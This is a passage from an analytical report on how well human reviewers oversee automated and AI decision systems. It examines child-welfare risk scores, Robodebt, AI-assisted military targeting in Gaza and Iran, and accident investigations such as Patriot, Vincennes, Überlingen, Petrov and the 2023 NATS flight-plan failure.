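Staff did better when the tool understated the risk. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30 per cent of the others. They investigated referrals that should have carried the mandatory flag at roughly the same rate whatever the displayed score, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low. Except at the highest scores, staff showed no such clear pattern of resisting scores that were too high.

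The workers did use the tool, and they followed it more often when it was right. After its launch, they investigated 71 per cent of the referrals that deserved a mandatory flag, up from 58 per cent of comparable referrals before. The share of all referrals they investigated stayed at about 45 per cent.

"Wrong" here means different from the tool's own correct score, which is only a prediction about a child. De-Arteaga and colleagues partly address this by using what social workers found on visits. Of the investigated referrals with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, and for 15 per cent of the rest. But nobody visits a family whose referral the hotline closes, so the visits cannot show how many children staff wrongly passed over.

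Staff also seem to have corrected individual cases without discovering the underlying fault. According to the paper, they might have spotted it if the tool had displayed the figures that went into each score, but they might then have trusted those figures and stopped opening the original records. An agency that relies on reviewers to correct individual cases still needs someone to look for patterns across them.

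### Robodebt and the missing reviewer

Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong after the government removed most of the human checking. The software, which was not AI, looked for overpayments by comparing the income people had reported to the benefits agency each fortnight with their annual income in tax records.

Before the scheme, compliance officers investigated these mismatches and could ask employers for payroll details. From 2016 an automated system sent people instructions to explain the difference. If they did not reply or could not find old payslips, the software divided their annual income evenly across the year and calculated a debt from the average.

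Suppose a student lived on benefits for six months, correctly reporting no income, then found a job and earned A$26,000 in the other six. Averaging spreads her salary over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have concealed A$1,000 in each fortnight she was on benefits. Anyone who looked at her payslips would see the mistake immediately. Under Robodebt, the only person likely to look was the student, who might have to find payslips from years before.

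Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the number of cases rose from around 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. According to the Federal Court of Australia, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people by the time the scheme ended. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal."

Some human reviewers caught the error. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled several times that averaged income did not prove a debt. The department did not appeal and accepted each ruling for the person who had complained, but it kept sending other recipients demands based on averaged income until late 2019. Carney had authority only over individual debts, not the whole scheme, and his rulings were not published, so other recipients could not learn from them.

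### Why the outcomes differed

The three agencies did different work under different laws, so comparing them cannot isolate a single cause. But the pattern is consistent with the conditions for effective oversight.

| | Poland | Allegheny | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could catch an error first | A clerk | A hotline worker | Usually the recipient |
| Information besides the system's result | The interview | The call and the original records | Payslips, if the recipient still had them |
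| Cost of disagreeing | Time, and possible trouble with superiors | A supervisor's approval for flagged cases | Gathering evidence that could be years old |
| Experience of judging cases unaided | Probably varied | Common, because staff had done so before the tool | Compliance officers had it but no longer checked most cases |

Allegheny's workers had the original records and knew how to read them from screening referrals before the tool was launched. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the records and the experience both probably helped, but could not test either. They ask whether people hired after the launch would do as well. Bainbridge had the same worry about later generations of operators.

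The authority to override a system explains little by itself about how often workers do so. Polish clerks could change a profile, apparently without a supervisor's approval, but hardly ever did. Allegheny required that approval for its highest scores, and its staff still rejected about a third of the mandatory flags. Whether workers have time to form a view and whether their office treats disagreement as normal may matter more than a formal obstacle to disagreement.

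Robodebt is strong evidence against removing human reviewers, but weaker evidence that nominal review helps. If the department had kept its compliance officers and given each of them hundreds of averaged debts a day to approve, they would probably have approved most of the false ones.

### Lavender and the 20-second claim

The records for military targeting are far worse. In April 2024 two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers to report that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to identify suspected members of armed groups in Gaza. The Cove, a professional development site run by the Australian Army, discusses the disputed figures, which include a list of 37,000 people, an error rate of about 10 per cent and 20-second reviews.

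The sources said officers used those 20 seconds mainly to confirm that the target was a man. If so, the review could catch a woman wrongly included on the almost entirely male list, but not a man whom the software had mistaken for a fighter. At that rate, one officer could have approved all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about five 40-hour weeks. If one name in ten was wrong, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake.

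The Israeli army acknowledged that Lavender exists but described it as "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources." It rejected the reported figures as baseless. It said that its systems help human analysts rather than replace them, and that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

The account from six people with direct experience is worth taking seriously, particularly because it damages their own side, but outsiders cannot tell how typical their units were. The army's statement describes its rules, but officers under pressure could have broken them or applied them in 20 seconds. Neither side has published logs showing when officers opened each recommendation, what information they viewed and how many names they rejected.

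The Cove argues that a clear review procedure is needed whether officers took 20 seconds or 200, which is disputed. That is true, but the difference still matters for judging what happened, because an officer with 200 seconds could at least open a second source of intelligence, while one with 20 would hardly have time to read the first.

### Targeting in the 2026 Iran campaign

The American campaign against Iran has produced more official information, mostly about speed and scale. *Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper Before the House Committee on Armed Services* (Cooper, 2026) reports more than 13,500 strikes in 38 days of major combat, or about 355 a day, one every four minutes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 targets were hit in the first 24 hours.

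The main software was Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* summarises a public account of its role by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified which unit was best placed to strike a target and proposed how to attack and with what munitions. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, adds that Maven can suggest targets and help to rank them, and that it condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. Anthropic's Claude scanned and summarised documents for Maven.

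Officials have consistently said that humans remain in the loop. In March, DefenseScoop quoted Cooper as saying that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot." In April, he told a Pentagon briefing that humans are "always in the loop," according to *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* in The Morung Express. A defence official told NOTUS that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities, but the directive does not require this for approved autonomous weapons.

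Cooper's statements may well be accurate about who gave the final approval, but they do not include how many of the software's suggestions people rejected, how long they spent on each or whether the rejections were right. The pace of the campaign does not provide this information either. One target every 86 seconds, as on the first day, would overwhelm a single officer, but 50 teams working in parallel would have more than an hour for each. Many targets were also on lists that analysts had prepared long before the war.

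Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them might be unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said the military was using them mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. These informed opinions are consistent with the concern that human review is nominal, but they are not measurements.

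### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a US missile hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. At least 175 people died, including scores of children, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The evidence that has since emerged mostly concerns old information, although many commentators quickly suspected AI.

The only official findings so far come from outside the United States. In September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the attack was indiscriminate and resulted from a reckless failure to verify the target (Rona, 2026, *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*). Rona thinks the mission could have argued its case more convincingly. The mission also found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes (Global Issues, 2026, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight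 of civilians*). This is a lower standard than proof in a criminal trial.

The Pentagon opened its own investigation in March. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) said the Pentagon would withhold the investigation's findings until after the midterm elections. It does not appear to have published them since.

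Most of what is known about the cause therefore comes from anonymous sources. CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, said the military had added the compound to its target database more than ten years earlier. A fence and a separate entrance later divided the school from the rest of the site. Another surveillance tool detected the changes, but its findings never reached the database, and analysts could not update everything before the strikes began.

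Former officials and people familiar with the campaign gave Albergotti a similar account, blaming human analysts. They said that military lawyers examine such target lists and that reviewers normally recheck each target in the day or two before a strike. If a reviewer noticed something odd, computer vision software could compare old and new satellite images, but nobody could say whether anyone had asked for that comparison.

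| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| US forces failed recklessly to verify the target | Finding of a UN investigation |
| Humans make the final decision on every target | Official US statements, without published logs |
| The database entry was old, and a correction never reached it | Anonymous sources |
| Human analysts were to blame, and AI was not | Former officials and anonymous sources |
| Investigators examined whether AI was to blame | US officials, in The New York Times (2026) |

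If the anonymous accounts are right, a machine had detected the change at Minab but the organisation failed to pass the finding on, so the failure was not automation bias. The reviewers would have had authority and, for a target chosen years in advance, potentially plenty of time. But their database showed a military compound, so even a conscientious reviewer could have approved the strike. Instruments similarly misled the operators at Three Mile Island.

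Those accounts do not rule out the software as a cause either. Central Command declined to discuss whether AI had a role, and people who worked on a programme have an interest in defending it. A system that turns database entries into strike plans within minutes also leaves people less time to discover that an entry is ten years out of date. The strike at Minab went ahead, so an override log would have recorded an approved target and shown no problem.

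There is little evidence about Maven's wider effect on civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined Maven's early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians, which rose after the system was introduced. That contradicts the common claim that such systems reduce civilian harm, but it does not show that Maven caused the increase. The Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year the Pentagon started Project Maven.

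The Pentagon may not have enough staff to do this kind of analysis itself. The office it chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to a GAO finding reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The senior review of autonomous weapons may not produce the missing records either, because software that only nominates targets can fall outside it.

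### Missing records in air traffic control and patent examination

Air traffic control keeps excellent records of outcomes. The FAA stores radar tracks and radio recordings, and its software flags when two aircraft come closer than the rules allow. If controllers became worse at separating traffic, the agency would have a good chance of noticing. Their separation decisions have no override rate, because controllers choose the instructions themselves.

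SMART makes recommendations, but the FAA has not published how many its staff reject. Even a complete log would be hard to interpret. If a manager refuses to reroute 30 flights and the sector handles the traffic, the refusal looks right, but controllers may have had to work unusually hard. If the manager accepts, nobody sees what would have happened without the reroute. The weather forecast behind the recommendation is easier to judge, because the manager's decision doesn't affect the weather. The FAA could start by publishing how accurate SMART's weather forecasts were and whether managers rejected recommendations more often when the forecast was wrong.

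An override rate would hardly make sense for patent examiners, because a search tool gives them a ranked list of documents rather than a verdict to accept or reject. A better measure is how often examiners reject a claim using a document from outside the list. If they never do, either the tool finds everything relevant or examiners have stopped looking elsewhere, and only an independent search could show which.

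The USPTO already has many of the records needed to study human review. Its quality reviewers re-examine samples of examiners' decisions, and application files usually contain a history of the examiner's searches. But no published figures appear to separate errors that began with an AI tool from other errors. A simple first step would be to study the pilot that sends applicants up to ten documents before examination. The office could compare each list with the documents the examiner later relied on.

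Without such figures, an agency cannot offer its human reviewers as proof that an AI system is safe. The Polish government could truthfully have said that a clerk was able to change every profile, and Allegheny learned how its staff handled wrong scores only because the software broke. The lack of figures does not show that reviewers in any of these fields are failing. Air traffic control has a strong safety record, and patent examiners have hours for each case.

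## Accident investigations where people and automation disagreed

After a serious accident, investigators can often establish details that ordinary logs leave out, such as what each person saw, what the instruments showed and how many seconds remained. In Iraq in 2003, American missile crews trusted a machine that was wrong. A warship's crew in the Persian Gulf misread correct information from their system in 1988. Over southern Germany in 2002, a controller and a collision-avoidance system gave opposite instructions. In 1983 a Soviet officer disbelieved a false missile warning, though no official report on that incident appears to be public.

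### Patriot batteries in Iraq

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes of the US Army's Patriot air-defence missile system. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Switching to automatic therefore moves the crew from in the loop to on the loop.

Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower, where the sky is more crowded and objects are easier to mistake for one another. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired ballistic missiles that came too fast for operators to control each interception themselves.

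Late on 22 March 2003 (UTC), a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, on their display. It appeared to be heading straight for them. Their equipment sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, and their missile killed both men in the Tornado.

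The British inquiry's findings appear in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The crew had complied with their rules of engagement, and the inquiry found contributing causes almost everywhere else:

- The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them.
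- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace.
- Nobody had loaded one of the two sets of IFF codes, the unencrypted one that all coalition aircraft used.
- The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit.
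- The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but not to identify false alarms.

If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. They had the authority to wait, but their display gave them no reason to, and they believed they were about to be hit.

Commanders responded by putting the launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. This gave them a chance to check a target before firing, because nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. In early April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he meant only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired.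 With no ballistic missile to find, its missile hit a US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot.

The safeguard had added a human decision, but the person making it did not realise what he was deciding. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this unfair hindsight because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he is not a neutral witness, but the British findings on training support him. The tactical director risked becoming what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for the failure of an automated system over which they had limited control.

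### Four thousand friendly flights for every missile

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, reviewed Patriot's whole record in the war. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the board counted eight interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

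When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, a very accurate system can still be dangerous to its own side, because even very rare errors can account for a substantial share of its shots. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties, but these were 18 per cent of the 11 engagements Hawley counts. An operator who knows only that the software is rarely wrong about aircraft could badly overestimate how likely it is to be right when it recommends firing.

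The board found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust the software, which would suit a heavy missile attack but did not suit this war. It also found that the encrypted IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army had for 12 years trained Patriot officers mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied."

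The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. After the F-18 incident, the Air Force had already barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of combat, because a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for crews to request permission. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles. The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

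### The crew of the USS Vincennes

More human control would help only if people judged better than the software. The crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser, judged worse on 3 July 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight to Dubai, over the Persian Gulf and killed about 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks many aircraft and ships at once, recorded what each operator's console was showing, so investigators could compare the data with what the crew remembered.

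The times below are from the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

| Time (UTC) | What the aircraft was doing | What the crew believed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Taking off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that also served the military | Detected it 47 nautical miles away |
| 06:50 | Climbing and transmitting a civilian code | Reported an F-14 fighter after briefly receiving a military code |
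| 06:51 | Approaching, 28 miles away | The captain told his superiors he would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
| 06:52 | Climbing through 10,000 feet | Repeated their warnings, got no reply, and held fire at 20 miles |
| 06:53 | Still climbing | Reported that it was descending towards the ship; the captain decided to fire |
| 06:54 | At 13,500 feet, inside its airway | Two missiles hit it 8 miles from the ship |

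The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats throughout. One of its two guns had jammed, and the ship had heeled over in a sharp turn at 30 knots. Intelligence had warned of a possible attack over the holiday weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas.

A petty officer reported that the aircraft was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. He repeated the report whenever the internal radio circuit was free, eventually shouting it. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed it on without checking the altitude on his own console. That officer said he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person convinced of one account of events rejects or misperceives data that contradicts it.

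This case counts strongly against the view that people are the reliable part of a system. The correct altitude was available to the people who needed it, and none of them used it. But the case does not show that a fully automatic Aegis would have avoided shooting down the airliner. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. He thought that even without the false F-14 report, the crew would still have treated the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile."

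The design of the equipment also contributed. The captain's large screens could not show altitude in real time. The operator had to move the IFF equipment's interrogation area by hand to follow the target and had not done so, so the military code may have come from another aircraft back at the airfield. Crowe recommended better displays, including an indication of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

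The captain's superiors disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report might have been pivotal, while Crowe doubted that it settled the matter. Crist estimated that the captain really had less than a minute to decide. He issued a letter of censure to the air-threat adviser, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci ordered it withdrawn on Crowe's advice. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. The investigation left no one on the ship with a formal censure. The US military had investigated itself, without access to the airliner's flight recorders or Iranian witnesses.

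### The Gettysburg, and the lack of AI investigations

No official investigation published in 2025 or 2026 appears to examine AI decision support in an aviation or military accident. The closest is the US Navy's report on the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, which shot down a Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024. Published accounts do not attribute the error to AI.

The ship's crew mistook returning jets for anti-ship missiles, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The data link that should have shown friendly aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening, and the IFF equipment had been unreliable for weeks. Investigators cited an "expectation and false belief" that both were working. The crew also thought every friendly aircraft had landed.

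The *Gettysburg* fired at two jets. The two people in the first ejected before the missile hit, and the second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. In the carrier group, a military lawyer noticed friendly markings on something identified as a missile, and somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain still did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

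This time the U.S. Navy removed the ship's captain. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s* reports that investigators found his decision neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" given the information he had. The Navy also blamed too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning crew members who speak up firmly when they see a mistake. The crew of the *Vincennes* also needed forceful backup, as did the Patriot crews, who had no one with better information to contradict the display.

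More investigations may follow from the war with Iran. On 4 December 2026 an American aircraft shot down a US F-16 because of what the military calls "incorrect targeting" (Phillips, 2026, *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft*). *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) counts four US fighters lost to apparent friendly fire. It is too early to know whether software contributed to any of those losses.

### Two instructions over Überlingen

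On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet on paths that crossed near the German town of Überlingen. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that reads the transponders of nearby aircraft and works independently of controllers on the ground. If two aircraft get too close, their units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend."

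A controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident bureau (BFU), describes how little support he had. The only other controller had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. He did not know that maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert on his screen. He was working at two desks on two radio frequencies, and a faulty telephone distracted him while he tried to arrange another aircraft's landing. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision but could not get through by phone.

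The last minute went as follows:

- **21:34:42** TCAS warned both crews of nearby traffic.
- **21:34:49** The controller noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev to descend.
- **21:34:56** As the Tupolev began to descend, its TCAS announced "climb, climb." The Boeing's TCAS announced "descend, descend", and its captain obeyed.
- **21:34:59** A co-pilot without an official role on the Tupolev's flight pointed out the instruction to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down.
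- **21:35:03** The controller repeated his instruction and then gave the wrong position for the Boeing. Believing that he had solved the problem, he turned back to the other aircraft.
- **21:35:19** The Boeing's crew reported that they were descending, but he did not hear them.
- **21:35:32** The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. All 71 people aboard died.

The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed its collision-avoidance system. Either instruction could have prevented the collision if only one aircraft had changed altitude. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it.

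The BFU, which does not assign blame, named the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's decision to descend against TCAS as immediate causes. It also cited incomplete and partly contradictory international rules and the air traffic company's management. The Tupolev operator's manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions but also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction.

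In 2004 a man who had lost his wife and children in the collision killed the controller. Three years later a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic company, including three managers, of negligent homicide and acquitted four others. The court thus held people who had organised the night shift legally responsible, but by then the public had already learned the controller's name.

### The rule that puts the machine first

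Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that pilots follow a TCAS instruction whatever the controller says before, during or after it, unless doing so would be too dangerous. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, changed its procedures accordingly. Once a pilot reports a TCAS manoeuvre, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

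According to Albright's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (2012), American rules already gave TCAS priority over controllers' instructions before the collision, whereas international rules did not mention conflicts between the two. Albright also describes an earlier warning, a near miss in Japan in January 2001. A trainee controller's instruction contradicted TCAS, and two airliners carrying 677 people passed about 35 feet apart.

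A rule giving the controller's instructions priority over TCAS would not have solved the problem. The Boeing's crew had received no instruction from Zurich, so they would still have followed TCAS and descended. The TCAS units can coordinate only if both crews comply, and the controller could not see the TCAS instructions to either crew. FlightGlobal quotes the BFU's conclusion that the system's design allows no procedure after an instruction except following it.

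Under the rule, the pilot still flies the aircraft but has little choice about what to do. In terms of Parasuraman and colleagues' model, TCAS analyses the situation and decides, while the pilot acts. The pilot is still in the loop, but safety depends on the pilot following the instruction without stopping to weigh it against other evidence. Regulators ordinarily want people to question automation, but here they deliberately discourage it.

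Patriot's crews had also learned to obey their system, with disastrous results, so the rule needs a justification that does not apply equally to missiles. The main difference is the harm a false alarm causes. A pilot who follows an unnecessary TCAS instruction usually changes altitude by a few hundred feet and then returns, although a sudden manoeuvre can injure passengers. A Patriot crew that acts on a false classification kills somebody. TCAS also relies on replies from working transponders, whereas Patriot classified aircraft as hostile partly because they did not reply.

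The Überlingen collision supports limiting human authority where people have only seconds to act, the machine has better information about a narrow problem, and following an unnecessary instruction does little harm. It does not support requiring a military officer to accept a machine's target list. It also suggests that agencies should decide in advance who prevails when a person and a machine disagree, because the Tupolev's crew had to work that out with half a minute left.

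### Petrov's false alarm

Stanislav Petrov is the usual example of a person who averted disaster by rejecting an automated warning. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet lieutenant colonel was on duty at a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. His job was to assess the warning and report to his superiors. He reported a false alarm, and no missiles arrived. Soviet specialists later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warning.

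Petrov gave several reasons in interviews. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense. As an engineer who had worked on the system's procedures, he knew it was new and did not fully trust it. Ground-based radar, independent of the satellites, showed nothing, although missiles launched that recently would not yet have been in its view. He also said he had put the odds at about even.

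The incident is reasonably well attested, but the evidence for its details is much weaker than the *Vincennes* data tapes. Yuri Votintsev, the retired general who had commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces, made the false alarm public in the 1990s. Most of what is known about Petrov's reasoning comes from accounts he gave years later.

His role is also easy to exaggerate. Petrov could not launch anything, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. Russia's mission to the UN said in 2006 that a decision to use nuclear weapons could never have rested on a single source of data. Russia had an interest in saying so, but Soviet leaders would presumably have wanted confirmation from the radar. His superiors did not reward him, and he said they reprimanded him for not keeping his log up to date.

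Petrov's reasoning was more similar to that of the *Vincennes* crew than the outcomes suggest. Both interpreted ambiguous evidence according to what they expected an attack to look like, but only Petrov's expectation happened to be right. His specific knowledge of how his system could fail helped him more than any general human tendency to doubt.

### Authority, information, time and skill

| Case | Authority | Information | Time | Skill |
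|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | Crews could hold fire, but one order set off an automatic launch | Wrong classifications, missing codes and poor communications | About a minute for the Tornado | Trained to trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | The captain could hold fire | Correct on the consoles, wrong in spoken reports | Under five minutes from learning of the threat, with under one for the final decision | Qualified crew, but a key air-defence post had gone to an inexperienced officer |
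| Überlingen, 2002 | Controller and TCAS both gave instructions, with no clear priority | The controller could not see the TCAS instructions | 43 seconds from his instruction to the collision | All licensed, but the Tupolev's crew had not practised with TCAS in a simulator |
| Petrov, 1983 | Could judge the warning and report it, but not launch | A satellite alarm without confirmation from radar | Minutes | Knew the system's weaknesses as an engineer |

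In the one successful case, Petrov had both a reason to doubt his system and a few minutes to look for other evidence. None of the other three cases had both. Formal authority explains little of the difference, since the *Vincennes* captain had far more of it than Petrov, who could only advise. Correct information was not enough either, since the *Vincennes* had it.

Four cases cannot prove that this combination was decisive. They are also famous cases, and fame is a poor way to choose a sample.

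### The errors nobody investigates

Investigators cannot estimate from accident reports how often human oversight succeeds, because usually nobody studies the cases where a person rejects a bad automated recommendation and no accident follows.

Someone who read only accident reports could recommend forbidding overrides even when overrides prevent more accidents than they cause. Suppose operators override a system 1,000 times and are right 900 times. If one in 20 of the 100 mistaken overrides leads to an accident, investigators will write five reports, all about a human wrongly overruling the machine. If the 900 system mistakes that operators caught were just as dangerous, forbidding overrides would prevent five accidents and cause 45.

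The same bias hides cases where automation worked, because passengers may never know that TCAS prevented a collision after a controller's mistake. *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), which Europe's air traffic organisation, EUROCONTROL, was preparing when the Überlingen collision happened, describes seven encounters that did not end in a collision. In five, inadequate responses to TCAS reduced safety, and in one of these a controller's instruction had contradicted TCAS. In the other two, crews followed TCAS accurately and greatly improved their safety. Someone who knew only about Überlingen would miss both the earlier warning about inadequate responses and the evidence that TCAS worked.

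Incidents like Petrov's usually stay secret, and his became public only because the Soviet Union collapsed and a retired general talked about it. In cases that are still secret, other officers may have dismissed false warnings or believed warnings that their superiors dismissed.

Accident reports are good evidence of how oversight can fail, because one clear case is enough to show that a type of failure is possible. To learn how common it is, an agency would have to investigate near misses and a sample of disagreements that ended without incident just as carefully. Civil aviation does some of this through incident reporting. According to Hawley, the US Army had heard anecdotal reports of Patriot close calls in 1991 and had seen similar incidents in later operational tests, but acted on neither before the invasion of Iraq.

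## Whether people can take over when automation fails

The crews of the *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries had to judge machines that were still running, but when automation stops altogether, people have to do its work themselves. There may be too few of them for the workload, or they may have lost the skill. An agency can solve a staff shortage by hiring, but adding people who are out of practice does not solve a lack of skill.

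### One flight plan and two computers

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday and one of the busiest days of the year, the flight plan processing system at the British air traffic provider NATS failed. The software was not AI, but controllers depend on the plans it processes to know each aircraft's type, route and expected times.

The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to a single flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The software had to use waypoints, which are named positions along a route, to work out where the flight would leave UK airspace. It selected DVL, the code for Deauville in France, because DVL also appeared in the airline's original plan. But in that plan, DVL referred to Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The aircraft therefore seemed to leave UK airspace before entering it.

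The designers had programmed the system to shut down in such a case, so that it could not pass bad data to controllers. A backup computer took over, ran the same software on the same plan and shut down too. The sequence took about 20 seconds. NATS found in 2024 that the original 2018 software would have sent the plan to a person and carried on processing the others, but the supplier's 2021 rewrite had left out the necessary check.

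### Sixty plans an hour

Staff at the Swanwick control centre started entering flight plans by hand at seven terminals. They could manage about 60 an hour, while the automatic system typically processed 800 in a busy hour.

At those rates, the backlog would have grown by 740 plans an hour, reaching about 4,400 in the five hours and 55 minutes that automatic processing was down. Clearing them by hand would have taken another 73 hours, even if no new plans had arrived. The staff at those terminals knew how to enter a flight plan, but skill could not have made up a thirteenfold difference in speed.

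NATS avoided most of that backlog by cutting traffic. It had stored four hours of flight data, which gave it some time, but the data became less accurate as aircraft changed their routes and speeds. NATS reckons that after about two hours there are too many changes for people to enter by hand. Staff therefore gave priority to updating data for aircraft already in the air, which is why the limit on flights eventually fell below 60 an hour.

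| Local time | Search for a fix | Limit on flights per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both computers shut down | None |
| 09:06 | On-site engineers phone a system specialist at home | None |
| 11:00 | Specialist is driving to Swanwick | 360 |
| 11:53 | NATS contacts its design expert | 360 |
| 12:30 | Repeated restarts have failed | 60 |
| 12:39 | NATS contacts the manufacturer | 60 |
| 13:00 | Engineers have isolated the faulty plan | 30 |
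| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes | 30, then gradually lifted by 18:03 |

NATS checked its radar data and safety reports and found no flight safety events caused by the failure. About three quarters of the day's planned flights still operated, partly because staff found 365 that they could safely exempt from the limits. But the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers. Airlines cancelled the flights of about 300,000 of them, and another 95,000 waited more than three hours. The review put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

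### Four hours to reach the right person

NATS took more than four hours to call the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, which estimates that it found a solution within 30 minutes of hearing about the problem.

Its engineers had escalated the problem one level at a time, as their procedures required. The specialist on call tried to help remotely, then spent an hour and a half getting to the site to restart the hardware. Restarting could not work, because a separate message system kept sending the same faulty plan back to the computers. The engineers believed it was sending nothing, so they ruled out a single faulty plan as the cause and looked for more complicated faults. The manufacturer had built both systems and knew how they interacted.

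This was a shortage of knowledge, and it may get worse. The review expected the expertise needed to maintain the flight-plan system and the older system it feeds to be practically unavailable by 2030, because the staff who have it are retiring. NATS planned to replace both systems in 2030, 15 years later than an earlier target.

### Pilots without their computers

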